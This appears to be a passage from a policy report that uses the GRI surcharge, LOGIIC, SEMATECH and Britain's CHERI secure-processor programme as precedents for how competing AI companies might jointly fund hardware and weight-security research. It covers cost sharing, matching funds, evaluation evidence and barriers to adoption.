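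FERC dropped the plan after the industry opposed it, and in 1998 approved a settlement that phased out the surcharge over seven years. Industry funding would fall from $164 million in 1998 to at most $60 million a year in 2002–04, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement*. After that, any contributions would be voluntary.

GRI combined with another research organisation in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute. In 2004 the institute asked FERC to approve a surcharge that would raise $48 million a year for five years. Associations of chemical, steel, paper and fertiliser producers opposed it, as did gas producers and state consumer advocates. In its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004), FERC rejected the request because GRI had promised to end its own surcharge and its successor was bound by that promise. By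 then customers had paid $688 million under the settlement.

The surcharge lasted for 27 years, much longer than most voluntary funds in this field. It lost political support before it ran out of money, and FERC had a plan that would probably have kept it funded. The people who had to pay disagreed about whether the research was for them, and a compulsory charge gives every unwilling contributor a reason to oppose the whole programme.

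### LOGIIC: oil companies test the equipment they share

LOGIIC (Linking the Oil and Gas Industry to Improve Cybersecurity) is a partnership between oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It began in 2004, according to DHS's *Linking the Oil and Gas Industry to Improve Cybersecurity (LOGIIC)*. It studies industrial control systems, the computers and sensors that run refineries, pipelines and drilling platforms. Oil companies compete but buy much of this equipment from the same suppliers, as AI companies do with accelerators.

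The first project brought together DHS and 13 organisations for 12 months (Route Fifty's *DHS, industry use LOGIIC to combat cyberthreats*, 2006). Four were oil companies: BP, Chevron, CITGO and Ergon Refining. The others were research organisations, security firms and makers of control systems, including Honeywell, according to Sandia's *LOGIIC helps keep oil, gas control systems safe*. They combined several security products into one system that covered a facility's office and control networks. DHS then described the system for potential buyers. The project had to make existing products work together, which is much quicker than inventing a new kind of chip.

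In April 2010 LOGIIC became a formal consortium under the Automation Federation, an industry association, as Control Global's *LOGIIC Consortium aims to improve oil & gas infrastructure security* announced. The federation hosts the consortium and signs agreements with its members and everyone else who works on a project. LOGIIC's rules require it to be impartial and favour no supplier, according to ISASecure's *Automation Federation releases report commissioned by LOGIIC*. Impartiality matters because a test that finds flaws in one company's product could help its competitors.

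DHS pays the research institute SRI International to lead the technical work (SRI International's *SRI leads collaborative effort that uncovered cybersecurity issues*). The oil companies therefore have one less cost to divide among themselves, and the project leader works for none of them. LOGIIC does not appear to have published its project budgets or its formula for sharing the remaining costs, so it is unclear how much the companies pay compared with the government.

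Results go to LOGIIC first, and the public gets a summary later. This was the plan for Project 12, in which the security company Dragos helped test safety instruments, the sensors that detect when a plant is becoming dangerous (Wightman, Vajda and Cowell, *Dragos Collaborates with LOGIIC to Improve Awareness Around Sensor Level Cybersecurity*). The project looked for vulnerabilities and recommended safer designs and settings (Industrial Cyber, *LOGIIC program completes Project 12 testing to review and study cybersecurity issues*). LOGIIC has also published a report on virtualisation, which lets one physical machine in a control system do the work of several.

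Members therefore get more detail earlier, while other oil companies can still learn from the summaries. Short projects also limit what a member can lose if a partner leaves. AI companies could copy this fairly easily, for example by jointly hiring a laboratory to test whether the accelerators they all buy leak information through their power use. Chip makers would have to cooperate, but a group of their largest customers would be well placed to insist. LOGIIC is weaker evidence that companies would jointly pay to develop a replacement for a product that failed.

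### An incentive that nobody used

In April 2023 FERC, on Congress's instructions, issued a rule that lets utilities earn a profit on cyber security spending, to encourage them to spend more. Utilities normally recover operating expenses from customers without a profit. Under the rule, they can treat approved cyber security expenses as an investment, recover them over up to five years and earn a return on the part still outstanding. The spending must be voluntary, and the incentive ends if the spending becomes mandatory, according to FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*.

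By 27 September 2024, no utility had applied for FERC's cybersecurity incentive, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm thought the main reason was that the incentive was too small. A utility that spent $3 million, recovered $600,000 at the end of each year and earned 10% a year on the unrecovered balance would receive $900,000 in returns over five years. Part of that would only compensate it for getting its money back later. It would also have to pay for a complex application, which opponents could contest. If the case went to a hearing, legal fees could exceed the benefit.

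FERC had considered a more generous version that added a bonus of two percentage points to the rate of return, but dropped the bonus from the final rule (American Public Power Association). In the $3 million example, it would have added $180,000 over the five years, which might not have changed many decisions either.

The incentive was also narrow. FERC pre-approved spending only on participation in a federal threat-sharing programme and on monitoring of a utility's internal networks. To get the incentive for anything else, a utility had to prove that the spending would materially improve security. Both pre-approved items are mostly operational, so the rule offered little to a utility that wanted to fund research.

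FERC excluded spending related to electricity sales at market prices, unless the seller applied for a regulated rate. FERC could reward a utility by changing what customers paid, but this works only where a regulator sets the price.

### What AI companies lack

| | Electric utilities before the 1990s | Gas pipelines before the late 1980s | Oil companies in LOGIIC | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
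| Does a regulator set their prices? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do they compete for the same customers? | Rarely | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Who pays for shared research? | Customers | Customers | Companies and taxpayers | Companies and some donors |

No regulator approves AI companies' prices, so none can promise that the companies will recover their research costs from customers. OpenAI could add a security charge to its subscriptions, but its customers could switch to Google. A charge on all US AI companies would prevent this, but they would still compete with foreign models and with models that anyone can download, just as gas pipelines competed with fuels that carried no surcharge.

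AI companies are more like oil companies than utilities because they don't have separate territories. A utility could help a distant utility without losing customers, but Anthropic and OpenAI often sell to the same businesses. AI companies would therefore probably find it easier to agree on short, limited projects than on a joint institute with a large general budget.

The US government also has no AI equivalent of FERC's surcharge, so Congress would have to create a levy. A charge on large chip purchases might be simple to collect, because five US companies own most of the world's AI computing power and few firms supply the accelerators. But, like the fertiliser factory that paid for research on furnaces, a drug company that buys accelerators to search for new medicines might have little interest in protecting the weights of a leading AI model.

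A law could instead require companies to spend a minimum amount on shared research but let them choose where. Issues in Science and Technology published such a proposal for the energy industry in the 1990s. The proposed rate of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 0.5% of the average price of electricity, would have raised about $1 billion a year. Companies could have met the requirement by funding EPRI, GRI or similar organisations. AI companies with this choice would probably prefer research close to their own products, as EPRI's members did, so the law would need to define shared research strictly.

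The threat of a levy might be enough to get AI companies to fund shared research, as it was for the utilities in 1971. But agreeing cost the utilities little, because their customers would pay either way. AI companies would pay more of the cost themselves, so they would have a stronger reason to fight the levy and offer Congress a smaller programme instead.

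## SEMATECH: competing chip makers and a government that matched their money

Like AI companies today, US chip makers in the 1980s competed for the same customers and could not recover research costs through regulated prices. But in 1987 they founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve the machines and methods for making chips. The US government paid about half the cost. Economists have since tried to measure how SEMATECH changed its members' research spending.

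### The members and the money

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of chips. Most US companies had stopped making DRAM, the most common type of memory chip, and a Defense Department advisory board warned in 1987 that dependence on foreign chips threatened national security. A former SEMATECH chief executive told MIT Technology Review (2011) that Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, lobbied so hard for a joint response that he nearly let his own company fail. Congress authorised $100 million a year for SEMATECH for five years, on condition that its members contributed at least as much.

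The 14 members, which included IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, had about 80% of US chip-making capacity. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). A company with $50 million in chip sales would have paid 2%, and one with $3 billion only 0.5%. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford to join.

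Matching funds made membership a better bargain. If all 14 members had been the same size, each dollar of dues would have given a member access to $28 of research, half of it funded by taxpayers. Joining would have saved a member money if each dollar of SEMATECH's research replaced more than 3.6 cents of the member's own research spending. Without the government's share, the threshold would have been 7.1 cents. Matching also gives the government some assurance that the research is useful. In *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1990) argued that companies are unlikely to plan irrelevant research when they are spending their own money. Britain later used matching funds for the CHERI processor design.

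Joint research among competitors also carried a legal risk. US courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without weighing their effects, and the victims can claim three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk for companies that notified the authorities of their joint research project. Courts had to weigh the project's benefits against its harm, and victims could claim only their actual losses. Katz and Ordover (1990) pointed out in *R&D Cooperation and Competition* that the act did not protect companies that exchanged information about prices, costs or sales beyond what the research required.

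Webre doubted that antitrust law had been much of an obstacle. The act did not cover joint production, yet surveys found that companies had announced nearly one joint production venture a week over the previous 15 years. He thought the adversarial habits of American business were more likely to keep companies from cooperating.

### What the members would share

IBM and AT&T gave SEMATECH some of their proprietary technology to get it started quickly. Members also sent about 220 of its 400 technical staff to its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. But the founders had not settled how SEMATECH would improve chip manufacturing, and its focus "zigged and zagged" in the early years, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003). Companies in joint ventures often hold back their best technology and staff for fear of helping a competitor, as Webre noted. Some of this caution turned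 out to be unnecessary. When SEMATECH's members compared notes, many found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same kinds of problems, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992).

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, on a factory where members could develop and demonstrate advanced production methods. It built the factory in 32 weeks. In 1989, an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their own advanced factories from US suppliers. Orders this low threatened the suppliers' survival, so SEMATECH moved money from production methods to equipment. By 1991, about 48% of the budget went to outside research, mainly contracts with suppliers.

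Chip makers could also agree on this work more easily, because a better etching machine was available to all of them, while a production method might give one an advantage over another. Webre concluded that rivals can agree on a research plan if it affects competition among their suppliers rather than among themselves.

Non-members could free ride by buying the machines too. SEMATECH's contracts at first limited this by giving members the exclusive right to buy new equipment for a year, but suppliers lost sales as a result. Japan alone bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991. That year SEMATECH gave up exclusivity and kept only the members' right to order and receive new equipment first, which gave them a head start of six to nine months.

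LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave SEMATECH, and Harris did the same a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned its original purpose of developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, so the 11 companies that stayed had time to adjust.

In 1992 GAO found SEMATECH on schedule to show that it could make state-of-the-art chips with US equipment alone. GAO also said the original goal of regaining world leadership within five years was unrealistic. The US industry recovered, but Irwin and Klenow warned against giving SEMATECH much of the credit. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors.

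Congress renewed the funding after the first five years. By the mid-1990s the government had paid $690 million and members had paid the same amount, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*. GAO had complained that nobody had set criteria for ending the subsidy. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop taking federal money, and the funding ended in fiscal year 1996. Its members then paid more than before. SEMATECH also began to work with foreign chip makers, which it had originally excluded.

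### When cooperating rivals do more research

Competitors who plan their research together might do more of it, because they share the benefits, or less, because neither has to keep up with the other. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) works out which effect is stronger. In its model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. If a firm's research cuts its own unit cost by x, it also cuts its rival's by βx. The spillover parameter β ranges from 0, when the rival learns nothing, to 1, when the rival benefits as much as the firm that paid.

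A firm's research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs, but hurts it by making the firm a stronger competitor. In the formula for a firm's profit, the rival's research is multiplied by 2β − 1, which is positive only if β is above 0.5. Firms that maximise their joint profit therefore do more research than they would separately when β is above 0.5, and less when it is below, because each firm's research then hurts the other.

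Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and its price starts at $200 and falls by $1 for each unit sold. A firm has to spend 2x² dollars on research to cut its own unit cost by x dollars. The model then gives these results:

| Spillover β | Cost cut per firm, competing in research | Cost cut per firm, cooperating in research | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $11.4 | $7.2 | $18.3 |
| 0.5 | $9.5 | $9.5 | $26.1 |
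| 0.8 | $7.6 | $12.2 | $37.8 |

When spillovers are large, cooperation raises research by more than half. It also raises the firms' profits, so they don't need a subsidy to cooperate. But they still do only a third of the research that would be best for society (assuming that firms would also sell at cost). They ignore their customers' gains, so there may be a case for public money.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the model, and Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) found that it is higher if firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities. The result also requires the firms to commit to the research they agree on. Flamm and Wang note that in such models a joint laboratory produces the most useful research of all the arrangements when contributions are agreed, and the least when they are voluntary. SEMATECH's fixed dues kept members from free riding on each other but did not stop companies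 outside the consortium from free riding.

Nobody knows the value of β for most research. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that β is higher for general research than for work on a specific product, because firms find it harder to keep general results to themselves.

### Saving money or committing it

Irwin and Klenow used SEMATECH to compare two hypotheses about what a consortium does. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it stops companies from duplicating work. If 14 companies would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine, SEMATECH can test it once and save them $130 million. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it gets companies to pay for research that they would otherwise underfund because rivals would benefit too. Members' total research spending, including dues, should fall if the sharing hypothesis is right and rise if the commitment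 hypothesis is right.

Irwin and Klenow collected the accounts of 71 US firms classified as chip companies, including six SEMATECH members, for 1970 to 1993. Before 1988, the members spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research and the other firms 7.4%. Afterwards the averages were almost equal, at 11.4% and 11.3%. This comparison could mislead, because new companies that did a lot of research had joined the second group. They therefore compared each firm with its own past, allowing for its age, its research spending the year before and changes that affected the whole industry.

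They estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A 1.4-point fall equalled about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of the sample's research spending. When they asked all 14 current and former members about the effect, five replied. Two said SEMATECH had let them spend less, and three reported no change.

The fall in spending supports the sharing hypothesis, and if sharing is all SEMATECH did, the case for public money is weaker. Companies that save $300 million a year by working together have good reason to do so without a subsidy. Under the commitment hypothesis, the subsidy has a purpose because it pays for benefits that go to other companies. Irwin and Klenow accepted that both hypotheses could be true. If members had saved $350 million on duplicated work and spent $50 million more on research that helped everyone, their total spending would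 also have fallen by $300 million.

Flamm and Wang tried to repeat the study with the original data and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. With all firms weighted equally, the published fall of 1.04 points was really about 0.01. With larger firms weighted more heavily, there was still a fall of 1.5 points. The sample was also poor, because 12 of the 71 firms did not make or design chips and only 11 made a broad range of them, as all six members did. When Flamm and Wang compared only the firms that made a broad range of chips, they could not rule out that SEMATECH had no effect. Adding 46 firms and five more years of data did not make the estimates more precise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, as far as the data could be trusted.

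Their other objection is more important for policy. Irwin and Klenow assumed that SEMATECH's research replaced similar work by its members, but shared research can also make a company's own projects worth starting. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research and $20 million of product development to earn $45 million. Neither will start alone, because it would lose $5 million. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $35 million and makes a $10 million profit, so total research spending rises from nothing to $70 million. Sharing alone caused this increase, so changes in spending can't show whether a subsidy is justified.

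Flamm and Wang found it more telling that members kept paying after the subsidy ended. This is good evidence that the members valued SEMATECH. It also suggests that by 1996 they no longer needed the government's money, which is close to what Irwin and Klenow had argued. But the companies might never have started without that money, because in 1987 they had to commit funds to a shared factory without knowing how useful it would be.

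### What AI companies might agree on

Japan's chip and computer companies had faced the same problem in the 1970s. Five of them, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, joined a government-supported project on chip manufacturing. According to Katz and Ordover, they divided the work by how close it was to a commercial product. They did the most general research in new cooperative laboratories and more applied work in existing joint laboratories, while each company designed its own chips. Even so, researchers from different companies rarely worked together, and only 16% of the project's patents were joint.

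Competing firms agree more easily on research that is far from their products, but they are less willing to wait for the results. MCC, a US computer research consortium founded in 1982, struggled to balance long-term research with its members' wish for quicker commercial returns, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). SEMATECH mostly avoided this problem by supporting suppliers' projects that took one to three years. For this reason, a research grant summary published by Grantome calls SEMATECH a poor example for long-term research among competitors.

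Much AI security research is far enough from the product for competing labs to share it. Katz and Ordover observed that joint work on safety devices or pollution controls hardly affects competition, partly because customers don't notice the benefit directly. The same is probably true of joint work on protecting model weights. An exception is any method that lets researchers work faster inside a secure network, since a lab that was the only one to have it would gain time on its rivals.

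The condition about common suppliers is harder to meet. SEMATECH's suppliers had their own association of about 140 companies, many of them small and short of money for development. Nvidia doesn't need its customers' money, so AI companies would have to influence it through what they agree to buy. Google, which relies mostly on its own chips, would gain little from paying to improve Nvidia's. Defences against attackers who learn about a model from its answers don't depend on a supplier, and labs that developed them jointly would have to reveal how their models work.

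Shielded racks and devices that control what passes between secure networks are a better match. They have little to do with how good a lab's models are, and a supplier could sell the same product to every lab. Common methods for testing accelerators for leaks would also suit Google, which could apply them to its own chips. SEMATECH similarly developed common ways to evaluate chip-making equipment, and its members could use the results within a few years.

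An accelerator that shuts out a compromised host also meets the condition for labs that buy the same chip. But developing it takes years of research inside one chip maker, and labs that use different chips would not benefit equally. SEMATECH's record gives little reason to expect competitors to pay for that research together, even if a government matched their money.

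## CHERI: a secure processor design that was jointly funded and still lacks buyers

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design that keeps many programming errors from becoming security holes. The British government and technology companies shared the cost of turning it from university research into working hardware, much as the US government and chip makers did with SEMATECH. They had prototype boards by 2022, and a start-up received the first chips meant for sale around the beginning of 2026, but orders are still small.

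### How CHERI works

Programs find their data with pointers, which on an ordinary processor are just numbers that give locations in memory. If a program adds too much to a pointer, the processor reads or overwrites some other data instead. Attackers look for such errors in programs written in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to keep pointers within bounds.

CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, each of which holds an address, the bounds of the memory area it applies to, and permissions such as reading or writing. If a program asks for 100 bytes to store a message, it gets a capability for those 100 bytes. Each time the program uses the capability, the processor checks that the address lies within the bounds and that the permissions allow the operation. If either check fails, the processor blocks the operation and raises an exception, which the program must handle or else stop.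 A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. Each capability also has a hidden validity mark, which disappears if an attacker tries to forge the capability.

A CHERI processor would have stopped the Heartbleed attack on OpenSSL, because the attack read past the end of the memory set aside for messages, and CHERI blocks such reads. CHERI can also divide one program into compartments. For example, the part that displays pictures could receive capabilities only for the picture, so an attacker who took it over could not reach the program's passwords.

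These checks have drawbacks. Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers, so they take up more memory. Programmers also have to recompile their software and fix any code that assumes the old length. An attack that CHERI blocks may still crash the program, which could be dangerous in an aircraft.

CHERI also misses some memory errors. A program can free a piece of memory but keep the old capability, then use it to read whatever is stored there next. CHERI does not block this by default, and adding the protection would probably make existing software harder to port to CHERI, according to *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

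Memory errors make up about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities, according to UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025). CHERI would eliminate a smaller share, because it doesn't stop all memory errors by default. SCI Semiconductor, a start-up that makes CHERI chips, links memory errors to about 70% of cyberattacks, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). That is a much stronger claim, since many attackers use stolen passwords instead of exploiting software vulnerabilities. Faily found that CHERI by default appears to mitigate only two of the ten most dangerous types of software weakness. But that ranking covers all kinds of software, including websites, where memory errors are less common.

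### Nine years of research before the costs were shared

The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began work on CHERI in 2010 with support from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Arm, the British company whose designs dominate mobile phone processors, has worked with the Cambridge team since 2014. Britain announced its own programme, Digital Security by Design, in January 2019. The government committed £70 million and expected at least £117 million from industry.

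By then DARPA had supported the research for nine years, including the early period when nobody knew whether the idea would work. Companies were therefore sharing the cost of a design that had already shown promise. It is easier to get them to do that than to fund research with a 50% chance of success.

The largest grant, £37.5 million, went to a project led by Arm to build Morello, an experimental computer board with a CHERI processor powerful enough for a server. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public agency that ran the programme, also funded academic research, software development and trials in industries such as car making. Another scheme gave 51 companies early access to the boards. Other public bodies, mainly Dstl and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), added £30 million.

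The programme built what it had promised despite the pandemic and a chip shortage. Businesses and universities have used the Morello boards since 2022, and researchers formally verified the design. The programme also helped pay for two boards with much smaller processors. One of them, Sonata, costs about £340.

### Why everyone waited

DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) describes a deadlock. Hardware makers won't produce a chip that has no software, because nobody would buy it, and software developers won't write for a chip that doesn't exist. Customers haven't asked for safer chips, because most don't know about the risk.

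The first two parts differ from free riding because neither side benefits until both have acted. Suppose a chip maker must spend £40 million on a CHERI processor and would earn £60 million if the software were ready, but nothing if it weren't. The chip maker should build it only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the software will come. Software companies make a similar calculation about the chip, so both may wait even though both would profit from acting together.

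If a government pays half of the chip maker's costs, the chip is worth making even if the chip maker is only one-third sure that software will be written for it. Paying for the software in advance helps even more, because the chip maker no longer has to guess whether it will be written. Digital Security by Design did both. But if customers won't pay extra for security, the chip maker doesn't receive the £60 million and loses money even with half of its costs covered.

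Faily describes a similar deadlock over evidence. Software companies want to know what return they would get from moving to CHERI, and hardware companies want to know how large the market is, but neither can find out without the other. A public programme can supply some of this evidence by paying for trials, but it can't easily show what customers will pay until there are CHERI products to buy.

### What the evaluation could measure

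The consulting firm RSM evaluated the programme for UKRI and published its final report in July 2025. It judged the programme a success against its original targets for activities and outputs. But no commercial product with CHERI was on the market, so RSM couldn't measure any effect on cyberattacks, exports or productivity.

RSM relied mostly on programme documents, project reports and interviews. Of the 25 people it interviewed for the final evaluation, 21 had received money from the programme and only two were outside experts. Grant recipients know the project best, but they have reasons to describe it favourably, especially if they hope for another grant. A survey of participants produced 14 responses, six from businesses. The programme had wanted 200 companies to assess the boards positively, and RSM concluded that it had almost certainly missed this target because fewer than 200 had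 taken part.

The evaluation also had no comparison group, because RSM and UKRI agreed at the start that there were too few projects for a statistical comparison. RSM added that the digital security industry would not have developed such hardware without the programme. That may be true, but it is part of what an evaluation should test rather than assume.

### How much private money the programme caused

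Private co-investment came to more than £238 million, twice the target of £117 million, according to the evaluation. UKRI sorted the investment into three types.

| Type of private money | What UKRI counts | £ million | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | Companies' agreed share of the cost of funded projects | 4.4 | Several firms, including The Hut Group and lowRISC |
| Accompanying | Extra spending on funded projects | 102 | Mostly Arm, for the Morello board |
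| Aligned | Separate spending on related technology, prompted by the programme | 132 | 13 sources, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon |

Only the first two types, totalling about £107 million, went into projects the programme funded. Arm's spending is the easiest to connect to the grant. Arm had worked with Cambridge for five years before 2019, but there was no CHERI hardware of industrial quality until Morello. It seems unlikely that Arm would have spent £100 million on an experimental board without public money.

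The aligned spending is harder to judge. Spending counts as aligned only if the programme prompted it, but RSM had no way to estimate what the companies would have spent anyway. The aligned investors include Codasip, a processor designer. It built CHERI into a processor in 2023 without money from the programme, and UKRI says a customer prompted the work. Codasip may still have benefited from the programme's software and publicity, but if it would have served that customer anyway, the programme did not cause the investment.

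Microsoft is a stronger example. In September 2022 it announced CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for very small processors, which it had developed without a grant. Microsoft was already taking part in the programme, so the programme probably had some influence. But Microsoft also had its own reasons to work on memory errors, which have caused many of the flaws in its products, and DARPA's support had made CHERI known in the United States long before 2019.

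Some of the aligned money may not be private. According to a footnote in the evaluation, the total includes some contributions from other kinds of organisation, which RSM counted as private because it had no details. UKRI also valued the work of people who had received Morello boards at £1.7 million to £2.8 million. It multiplied 540 months of staff time by salaries from the job website Glassdoor, plus national insurance and pension contributions. This is a reasonable way to value people's time, but it doesn't show that anyone spent additional money.

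RSM nevertheless considers the total conservative, because several companies that had made large investments did not disclose them or had not updated their figures.

Whether the programme met its target depends on how much of the aligned spending it caused. Excluding aligned spending, private investment was about £107 million, £10 million short of the target. The programme therefore met the target if it caused at least 8% of the aligned spending, which seems likely. But total private investment is a poor measure of what taxpayers got for their money. Public bodies spent about £100 million, including the £30 million from Dstl, DSIT and others, so each pound of public money came with £2.40 of private money by UKRI's count, or £1.07 if aligned spending is excluded.

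SEMATECH's members paid dues into a common budget, so their contribution was easy to count. In Britain, companies spent most of the private money on their own work. An evaluator could learn more by comparing how much each company spent on memory protection before and after joining, as Irwin and Klenow did with SEMATECH members' research spending. Companies rarely publish such figures, but a government could require them to disclose the figures as a condition of the grant.

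UKRI also collected forecasts from a few companies, which expected to invest another £190 million to bring CHERI products to market. Even if they spent all of it, total private investment would reach about £429 million, roughly half of the £800 million the programme aimed for by 2027.

### Phones first, then small chips

The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in one of its standard designs. If the maker of a major operating system had then supported it, CHERI could have spread to hundreds of millions of devices. This would have broken the deadlock quickly, because a handful of companies control most of the mobile market. DSIT names Arm, Google, Apple and Microsoft as the key firms, and all four knew about CHERI.

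But the same concentration meant that adoption depended on those few companies wanting it. Phone chips are full of features and highly optimised to save power, and each new generation is expensive to design. CHERI would have to compete for space on the chip with features that customers notice, such as a better camera. Developers would also have to update an enormous amount of software. By 2025 RSM considered this route unlikely in the medium term. Arm says it is still interested, and it is designing its own system of compartments to be compatible with CHERI.

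CHERI had fewer obstacles in microcontrollers, the simple processors inside equipment such as sensors, industrial machinery and medical devices. They are cheaper to design than larger chips, and engineers can start from RISC-V, an open standard for processors that anyone can use. A new device may also have little old software to adapt. A factory controller may stay in use for decades, so its owner can save money if it needs fewer security updates.

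Microsoft's CHERIoT is a version of CHERI small enough for these chips. The British programme then paid lowRISC, a non-profit that develops open-source chips, to turn CHERIoT into test boards. SCI Semiconductor, founded to sell CHERIoT chips, used the same open design. Its founders include David Chisnall, who had worked at Microsoft Research. According to CHERIoT (2025), the first stable version of the specification covers the processor's instructions, the programming language and the compiler. A small team can therefore develop hardware and software together, which would be much harder for a phone.

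This change of direction was good for CHERI but less useful for AI data centres. The host computers that feed work to AI accelerators use large general-purpose processors, the kind Morello was meant to lead to. SCI and Codasip have announced microcontrollers and processor cores, so these products would not protect an accelerator's own memory. They might first help in the small controllers that start and manage servers.

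CHERI would also leave some of the hardest problems in AI hardware unsolved. The SL5 Task Force worries about a composition attack, in which a hostile host combines approved operations to copy model weights out of an accelerator. CHERI's checks on bounds and permissions would not block this attack if every operation stayed within its permitted memory.

### Fifteen teams move their software

The best independent evidence on how much work it takes to use CHERI comes from Dstl. It gave Morello boards and up to 12 months of funding to 15 teams from companies and universities, chosen from 29 proposals. Each team moved software of its choice to the boards. The projects included a smart camera, drone flight controls and a Python interpreter. One team worked on a cross-domain solution, which is on the UK government's list of research areas for AI infrastructure.

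Most teams had some success, and the changes were often small. One team moved a library of 216,650 lines by adding 10 lines to the tools that build it and changing 39 others, about 0.02% of the code. But Faily warns against using this number to measure the effort, because finding the right lines could take a long time. Code closer to the hardware was also likely to need more work.

The teams lost much of their time to missing tools, outdated instructions and an unstable system. One team had planned to use common scientific Python packages, but nobody had yet ported them to CHERI's main operating system. Another could find errors in separate compartments only by making the program print messages as it ran. As a result, many teams had to scale back their plans.

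Software also ran more slowly. One widely used framework for communication between programs lost up to 35% of its throughput, and machine-learning models took longer to produce answers. Faily couldn't tell how much of the slowdown came from CHERI and how much from the experimental board. This matters to buyers because a better chip can remove the slowdown caused by the board but may not remove any caused by CHERI.

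Faily based his conclusions on the teams' final reports, not on measurements he could compare between projects. The teams mostly tested whether their software still worked and did little to test whether it had become more secure. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how hard it is to move software to CHERI than about how well CHERI protects it.

Some teams found that CHERI's tools and hardware exposed memory errors that other tools had missed, and one argued that companies should test software on Morello even if they intend to run it on ordinary processors. This benefit could reduce demand for the chips, because a company can get safer code from a few test boards without putting CHERI into its products.

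Defence buyers also need detailed evidence of how developers designed and tested some software, such as aircraft software, and much of the open-source software around CHERI lacks it. A defence ministry that wants CHERI would have to pay for this evidence as well as the chips, or wait for suppliers to produce it.

### Few orders and more grants

The first products have taken longer than their makers expected. lowRISC (2025) said in April that SCI's ICENI chips would be available that year. In November the first ones were still on their way back from the factory, and in March 2026 CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) showed one running on a test board. Such delays are common with new chips, but software companies had to wait too.

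By September 2026 SCI had orders worth more than £2 million, government contracts worth £7.7 million, and partnerships with Google Research and Microsoft, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5m to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026). SCI's chief executive called demand "overwhelming", and investors put in another £5 million, twice as much as a year earlier. This is real progress for a small company, but its government contracts were worth almost four times as much as its orders, and the orders were worth less than 1% of the private investment UKRI had counted.

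CHERI's trade association, the CHERI Alliance, has been more cautious. Its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most users were still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots. Software was advancing quickly and hardware more slowly. The main barriers included limited commercial demand and a shortage of finished chips and skilled engineers.

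The British government has continued to fund suppliers. DSIT awarded the chip company EnSilica £5 million to develop a secure processor for critical infrastructure using Codasip's CHERI designs, according to the CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*. The award is part of a larger package announced in UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. In April 2026 the software company Wind River received a public contract to bring CHERI to its operating systems, according to BriefGlance's *Wind River to Build Hardware-Level Security with UK Gov't, CHERI Pact* (2026). These contracts are push funding, so the companies still have to find customers.

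PA Consulting and DSIT launched the CHERI Adoption Collective to involve those customers, bringing together organisations in energy, defence, telecommunications and chip making. Ravishankar (2026), in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, reports that PA had contacted more than 30 organisations, identified 25 high-risk systems and chosen six near-term uses. The next phase runs until March 2030. A chip maker can learn from such meetings what an electricity company needs, but a signed order is worth much more to it.

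The government could also require safer products. In 2024 DSIT's researchers advised it to recommend or require memory safety in public procurement. People RSM interviewed doubted that the government could insist on CHERI itself, but thought CHERI would do well under a general standard. A general standard keeps the government from choosing the wrong technology. But suppliers could also meet it with software written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, so a chip maker still couldn't count on sales. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026, may likewise increase demand for secure products without requiring CHERI.

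Cost sharing helped produce the research, but it had not produced a market by the time the programme ended. It may be too early to call the market a failure, because the first chips are less than a year old and industries such as defence and telecommunications take years to adopt new hardware. CHERI also doesn't prove that a promised purchase would have worked better, because Britain did not build the programme around one. Customers may have held back because the tools were immature or because the protection was worth less to them than its price. A promise to buy would have given chip makers a reason to improve the tools, but taxpayers would have had to cover any gap between the price and what the protection was worth to customers.

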